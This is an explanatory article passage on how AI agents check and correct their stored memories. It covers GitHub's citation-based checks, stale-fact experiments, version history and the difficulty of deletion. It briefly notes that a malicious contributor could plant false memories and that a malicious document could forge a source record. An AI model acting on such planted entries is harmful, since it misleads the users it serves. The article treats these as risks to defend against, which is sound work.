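GitHub tested this by planting entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines. It reports that the agents consistently caught the contradictions and corrected the entries, but it doesn't say how many cases it tried. Reading the cited lines is well suited to catching such errors, but would help less with a false claim about something the code doesn't show, such as why a team rejected another design.

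Permissions provide a second defense. Agents can create memories for a project only from the work of people who can change its code, and can use those memories only for people who can read the project. This prevents strangers from adding memories, but a mistaken or malicious contributor can still add false or harmful ones.

In trials, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. With memory, positive feedback on code reviews rose from 75% to 77%. These trials compared memory with no memory, so they don't show how much the checking contributed.

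The checks need only a few file reads, and GitHub saw no significant delay. It had considered a background service to merge duplicates and resolve conflicts, but rejected it because of the engineering work and the cost of model calls. The service would also have needed a way to reconcile changes when an agent read an entry.

### Can checking work outside code?

An agent can check its notes in the same way when the facts are in a database. Ren and Zhang tested this in *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), using changes that no message mentioned. In their example, an agent looks up a friend's phone number, sends that person money and saves the payment details. Later the number passes to someone else. The saved note still matches the request, so the agent pays a stranger. A rule for overwriting entries can't help, because the agent never received new information to write down.

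In one experiment, agents did tasks in simulated apps whose underlying data changed halfway through. An agent that searched its past notes was right 83.4% of the time without a change and 18.4% after one. It also acted on the wrong target 143 times, for example by paying the wrong person. An agent with no memory was right 68.9% of the time and made that kind of mistake once.

Their remedy stores each answer with the facts it depended on and a way to look them up again:

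reuse the answer only if *f*ⱼ(now) = *v*ⱼ for every stored fact *j*

Here *f*ⱼ is a read-only query, such as who owns the phone number, and *v*ⱼ is the result it gave when the agent wrote the note. If any result has changed, the agent solves the task again. After a change, this agent was right 70.6% of the time and made one wrong-target mistake. It was only slightly more accurate than an agent with no memory, but each success cost 25.7% less.

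The researchers wrote these checks for known types of task. On unfamiliar types, a version in which a model wrote the checks was right 55.9% of the time after a change. Checks that use few queries can also miss changes. For example, the agent might confirm which song is the most played by looking only at the songs that used to be in the top three, and miss one that had risen from fiftieth place. Checking every song would catch it but take many more queries.

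A citation is useful only if the model follows it. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) reports that models that could make only a limited number of checks often relied on an outdated rule without inspecting the newer record that withdrew it. Targeted rules for choosing which memories to check helped restore the accuracy of their decisions. For many personal facts, such as whether Dana still prefers morning meetings, there is probably no file or database to check, so the agent has to ask or accept some uncertainty.

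### What do source records and old versions add?

A source record showing that the owner wrote the deleted instruction, and when, could have helped. The software has to create this record, because a model or a malicious document could invent one. Source records take up storage, and they use tokens whenever the model reads them.

Models can also make mistakes when they link old and new versions of a fact. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) criticizes the memory product Supermemory for having a model infer these links without recording its confidence or leaving an audit trail. One wrong link can make a correction apply to the wrong fact without anyone noticing. One alternative is to include a full log of observations in every prompt, but the paper points out that this takes tens of thousands of tokens per turn on LongMemEval, even when the question has nothing to do with the past.

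Version history, as in Letta's MemFS, makes a bad edit reversible. But the old versions have to stay out of ordinary search results. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an obsolete value did substantially more harm than the same amount of unrelated text. *MoM* (2026) describes a system that keeps replaced values as background evidence, leaves a conflict open when it can't yet decide which value is right, and can reopen an earlier decision. This protects against hasty overwrites, but it requires extra storage and gives a fallible model more decisions to make.

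### Why is deletion difficult?

Users sometimes know that an entry is wrong when no automatic check could tell. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Remembers What You Took Back* (2026) gives the example of a memory that contains both "prefers outdoor seating" and a later note to avoid it because of an infant. A delete button lets the user remove the wrong entry immediately, but the user first has to review the agent's notes and spot the problem.

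Users often discover a problem in an agent's memory only after the agent has acted on it. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026), a newsletter article sponsored by a seller of memory software, describes an agent that reported a vendor approval as pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it. The article also quotes a survey of 435 papers, which found that researchers had paid more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored information than to governing it, recovering it or giving it up.

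Deleting an entry may not remove the information from memory. AAIF's *Agent memory* lists deletion as an unsolved problem once a system has summarized, indexed or shared an entry. If a user tells an agent about an illness and later deletes that note, a summary may still mention the illness, and another note may still list the medicine for it. The software needs a record of which entries came from which so that it can find these copies, and it then has to remove or rebuild each one.

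Raw conversations and old versions of notes let an agent recover from a faulty note, but they also preserve information the user wanted deleted, as Git's history does. A developer can have the software erase these records after a set time, but the agent can then no longer use them to correct older mistakes.
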